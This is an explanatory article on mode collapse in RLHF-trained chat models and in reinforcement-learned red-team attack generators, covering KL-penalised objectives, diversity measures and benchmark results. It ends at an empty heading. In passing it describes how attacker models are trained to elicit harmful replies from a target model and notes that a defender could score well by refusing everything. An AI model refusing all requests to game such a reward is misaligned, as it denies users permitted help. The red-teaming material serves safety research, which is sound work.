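# Mode collapse in reinforcement learning from human feedback and in red-team attack generators: causes, measurements and fixes

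## What mode collapse is and how the models in question are trained

Mode collapse occurs when a model mostly produces a few kinds of response, even though many others would be as good. The language models it affects include chat assistants, which companies train on human judgements of their replies, and attack generators, which developers train to find prompts that make another model misbehave.

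ChatGPT's jokes are an early and well-documented case. Jentzsch and Kersting (2023), in *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, asked the chatbot for a joke a thousand times, each time in a new conversation and with one of ten wordings. Every reply was grammatical, but of the 1,008 jokes they got, 917 were versions of the same 25. The four most common, led by one about an award-winning scarecrow, made up half of the total.

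Newer models show the same pattern in fiction. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, using prompts no more specific than "Write a story." They found that 88.3% of the stories contain at least one of the same 11 words. Half of the stories feature a lighthouse, and about a quarter contain the name Elias, which is about 900 times as frequent in them as in contemporary novels. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) found that, on average, a model gives its most frequent character name to about a fifth of the characters it names.

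A mode, in statistics, is a peak of a probability distribution. The term mode collapse comes from work on generative adversarial networks, image generators that learn in competition with a second network that tries to tell their pictures from real ones; such a generator could end up producing a few kinds of picture and none of the others in its training data. (Model collapse, one letter longer, is a different problem: the decay of models that learn from the output of earlier models.)

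### A language model as a distribution over texts

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which is how *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) sets up the problem. For any prompt x, the model therefore defines a distribution π(y | x) over all possible responses y, and in ordinary use each reply is one random draw from it. In reinforcement learning, such a distribution is called a policy.

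If a policy spreads its probability evenly over ten equally good jokes, two users who ask for a joke will get the same one 10% of the time. If training then raises one joke's probability to 91% and lowers the other nine to 1% each, the two users will get the same joke about 83% of the time. Neither user could detect the change from a single reply, because each joke is as good as before and the average quality is the same.

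Something similar happens with stories. Thennal and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, compared stories from ten models with human ones and found that the best models converge on a generic story. That story approximates individual human stories fairly well, but the models' stories as a whole are less varied than those of a population of human authors. Detecting the difference requires many samples and a measure of how similar they are.

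Collapse need not remove the alternatives, as the nine surviving jokes in the example show. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, gathered 750 metaphors for time from 15 models. A river appears in 80.5% of them, but 36 other comparisons also appeared, many of them only in replies that offered a list. Schaeffer and colleagues are sceptical of some stronger claims about the sameness of model output. They point out that replies to one prompt share a topic and a format anyway, so a high similarity score means little without a suitable baseline.

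Narrowing is not always a fault. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) describe an assistant that puts the chance of "yes" being the right answer at 90%. Users are better served if it replies "probably" every time than if it replies "yes" in nine conversations and "no" in the tenth. Narrowing does harm when the preference is about the distribution itself, such as a wish for gender balance across many outputs. Casper and colleagues call both cases mode collapse, but only the second fits the definition above, because the policy in the first case gives up responses that were worse.

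### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns a model that continues web text into one that answers requests in a way people like. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a close relative of the first ChatGPT, is the usual example. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with the language model GPT-3. A team of about 40 contractors wrote example responses, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). One copy of the resulting model becomes the policy, which further training will change, and a second copy is kept frozen as the reference model.

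Next, contractors ranked several responses from best to worst for each of some 33,000 prompts. People find it easier to say which of two texts is better than to score either one consistently; Ziegler and colleagues had tried absolute scores in early experiments and found them unreliable. A ranking of K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, each between a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l.

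These pairs train the reward model, a second language model that outputs a single number r(x, y) for a prompt and a response. Training minimises, over all pairs,

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. The difference between two scores thus becomes a prediction of which response a person would choose: equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of 2 predicts that the higher-scoring response wins about 88% of the time. The loss is small when the model confidently predicts the choices that people made.

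The next stage trains the policy without further human labels. The policy generates a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy's parameters. PPO compares the score with another network's estimate of the expected reward, then makes the response more probable if the score is higher and less probable if it is lower. Each adjustment is small, but training involves a great many of them. Ziegler and colleagues used two million prompt-response pairs in their version.

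Left to itself, this process would drift. The reward model has learned from texts that resemble the reference model's output, and its scores are a poor guide to anything very different, including incoherent text that happens to score well. Designers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The whole objective is

J = E[R] − β·KL(policy, reference).

E[R] is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which is the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the policy puts more probability than the reference model on the responses it favours. The coefficient β sets the exchange rate between the two terms. (InstructGPT's final version added a third term, to preserve the model's ability to predict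 ordinary text.)

In the joke example, if the reference model spreads its probability evenly over the ten jokes and the policy always tells the same one, the KL is log 10, or about 2.3, which lowers the policy's objective by 2.3β. J therefore penalises narrowing in proportion to β, and the distribution that exactly maximises J (the optimal distribution) also depends on β.

The people who built these systems knew that mode collapse was a risk. Ziegler and colleagues describe the KL term as partly an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness in the output. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which applied the method to summaries of online posts, states more explicitly that the term is there in part to deter the policy "from collapsing to a single mode."

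Direct preference optimization (DPO), a later variant, trains the policy directly on the preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often call this method RLHF too.

The other variant, group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), draws a group of responses to the same prompt and gives each an advantage equal to its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Four responses with rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 have advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, so the update favours the first two. In the implementation in *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), if all the rewards in a group are equal, the advantages are zero and the group has no effect on the update.

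### The attacker's loop

Red teaming means trying to find a system's failures before its users do. People can do it by hand, but that is slow and expensive, so *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) uses one language model to attack another. The attacker writes a prompt, the target model answers it, and a classifier estimates how harmful the answer is. When the attacker is trained with reinforcement learning, the classifier's estimate supplies the reward.

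Attack generators are trained with the same mathematics as before, but the policy is now the attacker, its output is a prompt, and the reward depends on how the target model responds to that prompt. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, write the standard attacker objective as the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model. The target model samples its answers at random, so the same prompt can succeed on one try and fail on the next. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) therefore defines an attack's reward as the average toxicity score over the target model's possible answers.

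The KL penalty keeps the attacker's prompts close to natural language. This matters because testers are looking for failures that real users might run into, and a gibberish prompt that produces a bad response from the target model is little evidence of those.

More recent systems add to this loop. Bullwinkel and colleagues give their attacker a specific harmful behaviour to elicit, let it converse with the target model over several turns, and use a large language model as the judge instead of a small classifier. They also retrain the target model, which then acts as the defender. The attacker and defender take turns learning from the judge's score, and each stays frozen while the other learns. On harmful requests, the defender's reward is one minus the attacker's. The defender also earns reward for helpful answers to harmless requests, because otherwise it could score well by refusing everything.

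### What the two settings share, and where they part

In both settings, each output is scored separately, whether by a reward model scoring jokes or a judge scoring attacks. A thousand copies of one joke therefore earn the same average reward as a thousand different jokes with equal scores. Bullwinkel and colleagues' judge scores the attacker's prompts for coherence and for faithfulness to the objective and the chosen strategy, but their reward has no component for variety. Hong and colleagues say that in the standard attacker objective, neither the reward nor the KL penalty gives the policy any incentive to produce new prompts.

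Common measures of success can also miss mode collapse. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) observe in *Diverse Preference Optimization* that a model can often do well on accuracy or on win rate (how often judges prefer its response to a rival's) while giving the identical response to a prompt every time. For attackers, the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks whose responses a judge classifies as failures. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained an attacker three times against a defender that was also learning. In each run, the attacks for a given behaviour ended up 37 to 39% closer together, by one measure, than those of the untrained attacker, while attack success improved throughout.

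How much this matters depends on the task. Someone who asks an assistant to classify a document or extract a date from a contract needs one good answer, and loses nothing if everyone else gets the same one. But such requests were a small part of what OpenAI's customers sent, and Ouyang and colleagues classified about 57% of the customers' prompts as open-ended generation or brainstorming, where repeating a request should produce something new.

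Developers also use assistants to produce data in bulk, such as training data for other models, and repetition directly makes that data less useful. When Lanchantin and colleagues had a Llama model generate 10,000 random people, more than a tenth of them were named Astrid.

An attacker's purpose is almost entirely to find varied attacks. Perez and colleagues wanted diverse test cases to catch diverse failures, and Hong and colleagues describe the ideal method as one that finds every prompt that elicits an unwanted response. If a target model has fifty distinct weaknesses and an attacker exploits the same one every time without fail, the attack success rate is 100% even though the attacker has missed the other forty-nine.

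In the first experiments, by Perez and colleagues, 3.7% of the attacker's questions drew an offensive reply from the target chatbot before any training. Reinforcement learning with a weak KL penalty raised that to over 40%, but 78% of the questions now contained the same word. A stronger penalty made the questions more varied, but they succeeded less often. As *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* noted in 2024, earlier methods typically achieved diversity or effectiveness, but not both.

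An attacker's loss of diversity can also affect the defender. If the attacker keeps producing one kind of attack, the defender trains mostly on that kind. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) points out that this reduces the coverage red teaming is supposed to provide. Bullwinkel and colleagues, whose attackers produced a narrower range of attacks as training went on, suspect that it also limits how well a defender resists attacks unlike those it trained on.

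## How diversity is measured in generated prompts and responses

Every measure of diversity assigns a number to a set of texts, so the result depends on which texts are in the set. Diversity within a prompt is the variety among repeated answers to one request, such as a thousand replies to the same request for a joke. Diversity across prompts is the variety among answers to different requests. It is lower when a model reuses details, such as naming the hero Elias in both a sea story and a detective story.

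Pooling answers to different prompts can hide mode collapse, because most of the distance between two texts comes from their subjects. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared answers from 18 models using embeddings, which are vectors that an encoder model assigns to texts so that similar texts lie close together. On a scale where 0 means the same direction and 1 means perpendicular, two answers by one model to the same prompt were 0.10 apart on average. Answers by different models to the same prompt were 0.18 apart, and pairs drawn at random from all prompts and models were 0.90 apart.

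The attacker that Tava trained wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful behaviours, which makes 21,528 possible pairs of attacks. Only 728 of those pairs (3.4%) concern the same behaviour. An attacker could therefore repeat a single attack eight times for each behaviour, and the average distance over all pairs would hardly change. Averaging within each behaviour detects that kind of collapse, but it misses an attacker that uses the same eight tricks for all 26 behaviours, because the attacks within each behaviour still differ from one another.

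### Word overlap

The cheapest measures count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. Distinct-n pools the n-grams of all the texts in a set:

distinct-n = number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams.

Ten copies of a ten-word sentence contain 90 word pairs, at most nine of them different, so distinct-2 is 0.1. The score falls as texts get longer, because any language reuses its common words. Expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD) tries to correct for this. It divides the number of different n-grams, U, by the number that N random draws from V equally likely n-grams would produce on average:

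EAD = U / (V · (1 − ((V − 1)/V)^N)).

The correction is weaker than it looks. In the version that *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) gives, V is the model's vocabulary size raised to the power n. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 10,000 tokens drawn at random would include about 9,060 different ones, so EAD is about a tenth higher than distinct-1. For pairs of tokens, V is 2.5 billion, so random draws almost never repeat and EAD is practically equal to distinct-2.

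Self-BLEU compares each text with the others. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many of a text's n-grams also occur in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU uses the generator's other outputs as the references:

Self-BLEU = (1/n) · Σᵢ BLEU(yᵢ, all other texts in the set).

Lower values of this measure mean more variety. Red-team researchers often compute it by comparing each new prompt with the earlier ones, as *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes.

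Word counts cannot distinguish a new idea from a new phrasing. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that, on story prompts, training raised one model's EAD from 0.23 to 0.80 while the average distance between its stories' embeddings fell from 0.54 to 0.20. N-gram measures also saturate early. In *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), they were near their maximum for sets that a language-model judge rated 2 or 3 out of 5 for diversity, whereas embedding distance kept rising up to the top rating.

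### Embedding distance and the Vendi score

Mean pairwise cosine distance is the most common measure of variety in meaning. For n texts with embeddings e₁ to eₙ, it is

D = 1 − (2 / (n(n − 1))) · Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j.

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) uses exactly this formula for chat responses.

The Vendi score uses the same similarities differently. It arranges them in an n × n matrix, divides the matrix by n and finds its eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ, which add up to 1 and describe how the texts' variation is shared among independent directions. Then

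Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ).

The result is an effective number of texts: 1 if all n are identical, and n if all are perpendicular.

The two measures can rank the same batches in opposite orders. Suppose batch A contains four copies of each of two prompts whose embeddings are perpendicular. Batch B contains eight different prompts, and the embeddings of every pair have a cosine similarity of 0.6.

Each batch has 28 pairs. In A, the copies form 12 pairs with a cosine of 1, and the other 16 pairs have a cosine of 0. The average cosine is 12/28 = 0.43, so the mean distance is 0.57. In B, the average cosine is 0.6 and the mean distance is 0.40. A therefore scores as more diverse by cosine distance, even though it contains only two distinct texts.

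For the Vendi score, A's matrix has two eigenvalues of 0.5 and six of 0, which gives exp(ln 2) = 2.0. B's has one eigenvalue of (1 + 7 × 0.6)/8 = 0.65 and seven of (1 − 0.6)/8 = 0.05. The sum −Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ is 0.28 + 1.05 = 1.33, and exp(1.33) is about 3.8, so B has the higher Vendi score.

The disagreement comes from an identity. Scale every embedding to length 1 and let z̄ be their average. Multiplying out |z̄|² gives the average cosine over all n² ordered pairs, including each text paired with itself. Without those self-pairs,

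average cosine = (n|z̄|² − 1) / (n − 1).

The formula gives (4 − 1)/7 = 0.43 for A, where |z̄|² is 0.5, and (5.2 − 1)/7 = 0.6 for B, where |z̄|² is 0.65. For a batch of a given size, mean cosine distance depends only on the length of the average embedding. If all the embeddings shift in one direction, their average gets longer and the distance falls. If they form a few groups that point in different directions, the groups partly cancel out in the average, and the distance can stay high.

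In *ProteinZero*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) use this distance to train a protein design model, but say that it may not penalise a symmetric collapse onto a few modes. They also calculate the minimum entropy that a given distance guarantees, which is never more than the entropy of a policy that picks between two outputs with equal probability.

An extreme case is four copies each of two texts with exactly opposite embeddings. Their mean distance is 8/7, or about 1.14, the highest possible for eight texts. The Vendi score also fails here, but by understating diversity. With plain cosine similarities, it gives the same score as for a single distinct text, because opposite vectors lie on the same line.

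### Contradictions, categories and probabilities

Measures based on natural language inference (NLI) use a classifier to estimate, for each pair of texts, whether one entails the other, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions raise the diversity score, and on the scale that Karouzos and colleagues use, a score above 1 means that contradictions outweigh entailments. NLI measures can detect differences of opinion between answers that share most of their wording. But contradictions may come from different viewpoints or from incoherence, and Karouzos and colleagues could not tell which their scores reflected.

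Another approach is to sort the texts into categories and count how many categories they cover. Wang, Xue and colleagues argue that Self-BLEU and embedding distance miss the variation that matters in red teaming, namely the kind of harm and the style of attack. They cross 14 risk categories with a list of attack styles and measure how much of the resulting grid an attacker covers. This measure counts two quite different attacks in the same cell only once, and it doesn't count styles missing from the list.

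In some tasks a program can do the sorting without error. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, built a benchmark called ModeBench from problems with many correct solutions, such as colouring a graph so that no two neighbours match. A checker decides whether an answer is correct and which solution it is. If q_c is the share of correct answers that use solution c, their measure of diversity is

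PCMD = 1 − Σ q_c²,

which stands for pairwise correct-mode diversity and is the probability that two correct answers use different solutions. Applied to the ten jokes of the previous section, the same formula gives 0.90 for the even policy and 0.17 for the collapsed one.

Token entropy needs no comparison of texts, only the model's own probabilities. If the model gives token v the probability p(v) at some position, the entropy there is

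H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v).

Adding this up over a response, then averaging over responses sampled from the model, gives the policy's entropy over whole texts. Its exponential is again an effective number, which in the joke example drops from 10 to about 1.6. However, entropy counts responses as different whenever their wording differs, so a model could score well by telling one joke in a hundred phrasings. Outsiders often cannot compute entropy because many commercial services do not reveal the full probabilities.

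### Attack diversity retention

Tava turned mean cosine distance into a before-and-after comparison called attack diversity retention (ADR). Let d_b(u) be the mean distance between the attacks that an attacker writes for behaviour b after u training updates. Then

ADR(u) = Σ d_b(u) / Σ d_b(0), with both sums over the same behaviours b.

An ADR of 1 means the trained attacker's attacks are as spread out as the untrained one's, and 0.75 means a quarter of the spread has been lost. The two attackers must be compared on the same behaviours because some behaviours allow more varied attacks than others. Behaviours with a larger initial spread have more effect on ADR. If the distance for one behaviour falls from 0.30 to 0.15 while another stays at 0.10, ADR is 0.25/0.40, or 0.63, whereas the average of the two separate ratios is 0.75.

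A validity filter drops attacks that are shorter than 20 characters or at least 1,500 characters long, and messages that the attacker opens with a stock refusal. Without the filter, fragments and refusals could increase measured diversity even though they are not attacks.

The confidence intervals come from a bootstrap. Tava redrew the list of behaviours at random 2,000 times, with repeats allowed, recomputed ADR each time and took the middle 95% of the results. Each redraw used the same behaviours for the trained and untrained attackers. The intervals show how much ADR depends on the choice of behaviours, but not how much it varies between training runs or between samples from the same attacker.

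Tava added length matching after seeing that trained attackers wrote longer prompts. The method sorts pairs of attacks into three bands by their average length, compares distances only within a band, and weights each band by the share of the untrained attacker's pairs that fall in it. This raised the final ADRs in Tava's runs by 0.07 to 0.09, so length explains part of the apparent narrowing. The correction is incomplete because the top band starts at 244 characters and has no upper limit. In two of the three runs, at least 92% of the trained attacker's pairs fell into that band from the eleventh update on.

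As with batch A, ADR can stay high when an attacker settles on a few very different templates. ADR is also relative, so an attacker whose prompts had little variety from the start can have an ADR of 1.

### What else moves the scores

Prompt length affects embedding distance even before training. Among the untrained attacker's prompts, Tava found mean distances of 0.24 to 0.26 for the shortest third of pairs and 0.20 to 0.21 for the longest third. An attacker whose prompts only became longer could therefore appear to have become less diverse.

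The encoder determines which differences between texts become differences in angle. Qiu and colleagues point out that developers train general-purpose encoders mainly to match texts by topic, and answers to one prompt already share a topic. Papers use different encoders, so a distance of 0.2 from one encoder is not comparable with 0.2 from another. A ratio such as ADR, which uses the same encoder in its numerator and denominator, partly avoids this problem.

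Sampling temperature controls how random a model's choice of tokens is. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, illustrate its effect with sets of five endings to a story about a fire next door. At a temperature of 0.25, four of the five were "It was a fire." At 1.1, all five differed, but one was ungrammatical. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at 0.6, although the makers of the untrained base model recommend 1.0 for it. Using the same temperature makes the models comparable, but it does not show each one as people would normally use it.

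Measures also respond differently to the number of samples. Category counts can only rise as texts are added, distinct-n tends to fall, and the Vendi score cannot exceed the number of texts. Mean cosine distance and PCMD describe two random draws, so extra samples make the estimates more precise without systematically raising or lowering them. When d'Aliberti and colleagues increased the number of samples per problem from eight to 32 for their smaller models, PCMD changed by at most 0.010. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) controls for sample size by comparing equal-sized random samples of the failures each testing method found and averaging over 20 such samples.

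These scores mean little without a measure of quality. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) notes that shuffling a sentence's words or adding nonsense can raise an automatic diversity score, even though people would not see the result as more diverse. Counting only good answers helps, but a simple count then depends on accuracy as well as diversity.

A model that solves a problem 10% of the time and spreads its correct answers evenly over four solutions finds an average of 0.73 different solutions in eight tries. If training then makes it correct every time, but 90% of its answers use one solution and the rest are split evenly among the other three, the average rises to 1.71 while PCMD falls from 0.75 to 0.19. d'Aliberti and colleagues condition on correctness so that higher accuracy isn't mistaken for greater diversity, and Karouzos and colleagues measure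 embedding distance only among correct answers. For attackers, Tava counts a fall in ADR as a reduction in diversity only if, among other conditions, the attack success rate has risen by at least ten percentage points, which excludes attackers that have merely broken down.

### Agreement with human judgement

Tevet and Berant designed a test of diversity measures that much later work builds on. Crowd workers wrote five responses to a prompt, making the content as different as they could. They then picked one response and rephrased it five times, producing a second set with varied wording but the same meaning. A good measure of content diversity should score the first set higher. A separate test checked how well each measure tracked sampling temperature. The table gives the range of rank correlations over three writing tasks, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

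| Measure | With temperature | With variety of content |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.76 to 0.91 | 0.33 to 0.57 |
| Cosine distance of sentence embeddings | 0.65 to 0.80 | 0.59 to 0.77 |
| Human ratings | 0.69 to 0.81 | 0.63 to 0.85 |

Distinct-n tracked changes in temperature better than human ratings did, but it was much worse at tracking differences in content. Tevet and Berant infer that temperature mostly changes wording. Embedding-based metrics came closer to human ratings on content but did not match them. Writing quality also biased the human ratings. In pilot experiments, people gave low diversity scores to sets that were varied but badly written, so the later instructions asked workers to rate quality separately and then ignore it when rating diversity.

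Embeddings did less well in a newer study by Qiu and colleagues, in which eight annotators judged 90 pairs of chatbot answers for similarity of meaning and of form. The embedding similarity of whole answers had a correlation of 0.42 with judged similarity of meaning, compared with 0.54 for BLEU, and no significant correlation with judged similarity of form. One pair had a cosine similarity of 0.85, but the annotators rated its overall similarity 2 out of 5. Matching the answers sentence by sentence with the same encoder raised the correlation with meaning to 0.61. Much of the error therefore seems to come from representing a long answer as a single vector.

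Word overlap beat embeddings here, the reverse of Tevet and Berant's result, probably because the materials differed. Tevet and Berant's workers deliberately reworded short responses, which makes word overlap a poor measure of their similarity, whereas Qiu and colleagues used longer answers to shared prompts, which are already close in embedding space. The gap between 0.42 and 0.54 is also uncertain because it comes from only 90 pairs.

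In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), three people rated sets of five stories from each of three training methods. The paper's own diversity measure matched their ranking of the methods better than cosine distance did. The raters may again have given varied sets low ratings because the stories were poor.

Embedding scores are safer for comparing methods over many prompts than for judging single texts. *One Model, Many Modes* found a correlation of 0.91 between novelty scores from embeddings and from a language-model judge when comparing conditions, but much less agreement on which of ten responses to the same prompt was the most novel. Human judgments also differ. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026), pairs of annotators agreed on 80% of the items when deciding whether two correct maths solutions used the same approach.

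### NoveltyBench and more recent results

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure diversity as people would judge it. The benchmark has 1,100 prompts that invite varied answers, 100 written by hand and 1,000 selected from real conversations with ChatGPT. Two answers count as different only if someone who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so a story retold with new character names counts as the same story. The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them, after finding that BLEU and similar scores diverged from their own judgements. The paper gives the classifier's accuracy as 79% in the main text and 71% in an appendix.

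The benchmark draws ten answers per prompt at a temperature of 1 and reports how many different ones the classifier finds. A second score, utility, also takes account of quality:

utility = ((1 − p)/(1 − pᵏ)) · Σ pⁱ⁻¹ · newᵢ · uᵢ, for answers i = 1 to k.

Here uᵢ is the quality rating of answer i, from 1 to 10, and newᵢ is 1 if answer i differs from the earlier ones and 0 otherwise. The patience p, set at 0.8, is the chance that a user asks for another answer. Repeated answers add nothing to the score, and later answers count for less because fewer users would see them.

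On the NoveltyBench leaderboard, GPT-4o gives an average of 3.9 different answers in ten and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives 2.8. The very small Llama 3.2 1B gives 7.7, but its utility score is lower than GPT-4o's (2.8 against 3.3) because many of its answers are poor. All twenty counts on the leaderboard are 1 higher than in the paper, so the ranking is more reliable than the counts. Within a model family, larger models often give fewer different answers. On the benchmark's hand-written prompts, eight of the researchers gave more varied answers than most of the models. Three leading models roughly matched the researchers when each was given its own previous answers and asked for a different one.

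The leaderboard's entries all date from March 2025, but newer models have the same problem. d'Aliberti and colleagues tested seven leading models of 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on the first three levels of ModeBench. The models answered 99.1% of the questions correctly, but their average PCMD was only 0.23. The most diverse model with under two billion parameters scored 0.57 but answered only 27% of the questions correctly. On one set of graph-colouring problems, all of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were correct, but 95.1% of pairs of answers to the same problem gave the same colouring. Asking more often barely helped. On programming problems with several hundred possible solutions, 512 attempts found between one and four.

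Qiu and colleagues tracked five model families from 2024 to 2026 using 25 measures of content, wording, structure and style. Answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while differences between models grew on 14 of the 21 measures that changed.

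## The case that the objective itself calls for narrow output

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that mode collapse is often what training would produce even if it worked perfectly. They work out which distribution maximises the standard objective exactly, assuming unlimited computing power and data. With common settings, that distribution puts almost all of its probability on one kind of response. The mathematics is short and uncontroversial, but researchers disagree about how much of the narrowing in real models it explains.

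### The optimal distribution

Written out for a single prompt, the objective from the first section is

J(π) = Σ π(y) · [R(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))], summed over all responses y.

Now multiply each response's reference probability by exp(R(y)/β), and divide by the total, Z, so that the results add up to 1. This defines a new distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z.

Rearranged, the definition says that R(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. With this in place of R(y), the reference probabilities in J cancel, which leaves

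J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π, π*).

Z is the same for every policy, so J is highest when the KL divergence is at its minimum of zero, which happens only when the policy equals the optimal distribution π*. If π* is narrow, better optimisation makes the policy narrower.

When β is very large, exp(R/β) is close to 1 for every response, and π* is almost the same as the reference model. Without a penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) presents the KL penalty as the obvious solution to this collapse, though one that gives up some reward.

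Suppose the reference model gives three possible answers to a prompt probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The first two are right and earn a reward of 1, and the third is wrong and earns 0. At β = 0.1, exp(R/β) is about 22,000 for the right answers and 1 for the wrong one. Multiplying these values by the reference probabilities and dividing by Z gives optimal probabilities of 0.857, 0.143 and 0.00002. The wrong answer almost never appears, but the first answer is still six times as likely as the second.

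To compare any two responses, divide one optimal probability by the other. Z cancels, and

log(π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)) = log(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) + (R(y₁) − R(y₂))/β.

The first term on the right compares the reference model's probabilities for the two outputs, and the second is the difference in their rewards multiplied by 1/β. GX-Chen and colleagues base most of their case on this equation.

### Small differences in reward

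Suppose the second answer now earns a reward of 1.1 instead of 1. The log-ratio of the first answer's optimal probability to the second's is ln 6 − 0.1/β, which is zero when β = 0.1/ln 6, or about 0.056. The first answer is more likely above that value because the reference model gives it a higher probability, while the second is more likely below it because its reward is slightly higher. The table gives the optimal probabilities of the three answers, in per cent.

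| β | Rewards 1, 1 and 0 | Rewards 1, 1.1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.0, 12.3, 13.6 | 73.1, 13.5, 13.4 |
| 0.1 | 85.7, 14.3, 0.0 | 68.8, 31.2, 0.0 |
| 0.056 | 85.7, 14.3, 0.0 | 50, 50, 0.0 |
| 0.02 | 85.7, 14.3, 0.0 | 3.9, 96.1, 0.0 |
| 0.001 | 85.7, 14.3, 0.0 | 0.0, 100.0, 0.0 |

At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, a reward lead of 0.1 multiplies the ratio between two responses' probabilities by e^100, or about 2.7 × 10^43. A factor that large means the reference model's preference between them makes no practical difference. Tuning β doesn't solve the problem, because the value that balances one pair of responses will usually be wrong for another.

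GX-Chen and colleagues checked the flip in a small simulation with 100 possible outputs. Two outputs were good, with rewards of 0.75 and 1.0 and log-probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95 under the reference distribution. The formula predicts the flip at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. When they trained policies at a range of β values, the preference switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

A slight preference can be enough to produce the collapse described in the first section's example of ten jokes. If one of ten equally probable jokes scores 0.1 more than the others and β is 0.022, the optimal distribution gives that joke 91% and the others 1% each. Yet by the formula used to train reward models, a lead of 0.1 means that only 52.5% of people would choose that joke over any one of the others.

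What matters is the size of the reward differences relative to β, so β = 0.1 is not a strong penalty in itself. A lead of 2 multiplies the ratio by nearly 500 million at that setting. Adding an entropy bonus with weight η doesn't change the basic pattern. The optimal distribution is then proportional to

π_ref(y)^(β/(β+η)) · exp(R(y)/(β+η)).

The bonus flattens the reference model's preferences, and it weakens the effect of the reward only as much as an equal increase in β would. Differences in reward still have an exponential effect.

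For assistants, this is the strongest part of the argument, because reward models give real-valued scores and two responses rarely tie. But although training pushes toward a narrow optimum, a given run may stop well short of it. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a small chat model, Qwen3-1.7B, with GRPO and a reward model, and tested it on NoveltyBench prompts. Its average number of different answers in ten hardly changed, from 4.01 before training to 3.96 after, although the distance between its answers' embeddings fell from 0.220 to 0.193.

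### Why a non-zero probability is a weak guarantee

One reply is that any response with a positive probability under the reference model keeps a positive probability under the optimal distribution, because multiplying by exp(R/β) cannot make it zero for any positive β. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, rely on this when they train a generator of subtly wrong reasoning steps against a model that learns to detect them. They add a KL penalty and an entropy bonus to the objective, and argue that these terms avoid mode collapse because every output keeps a positive probability.

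The premise is true, but it offers little protection against narrow output. With rewards of 1 and 1.1 and β = 0.001, the first answer in the example has a probability of about 2 × 10^−43. A billion samples a second for the age of the universe would almost certainly not include it. Ordinary language models give every text a positive probability, including gibberish, so a model can satisfy this condition and still tell the same joke almost every time. Diversity depends on whether the alternatives are likely enough to appear in the number of samples people draw.

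### Preference collapse

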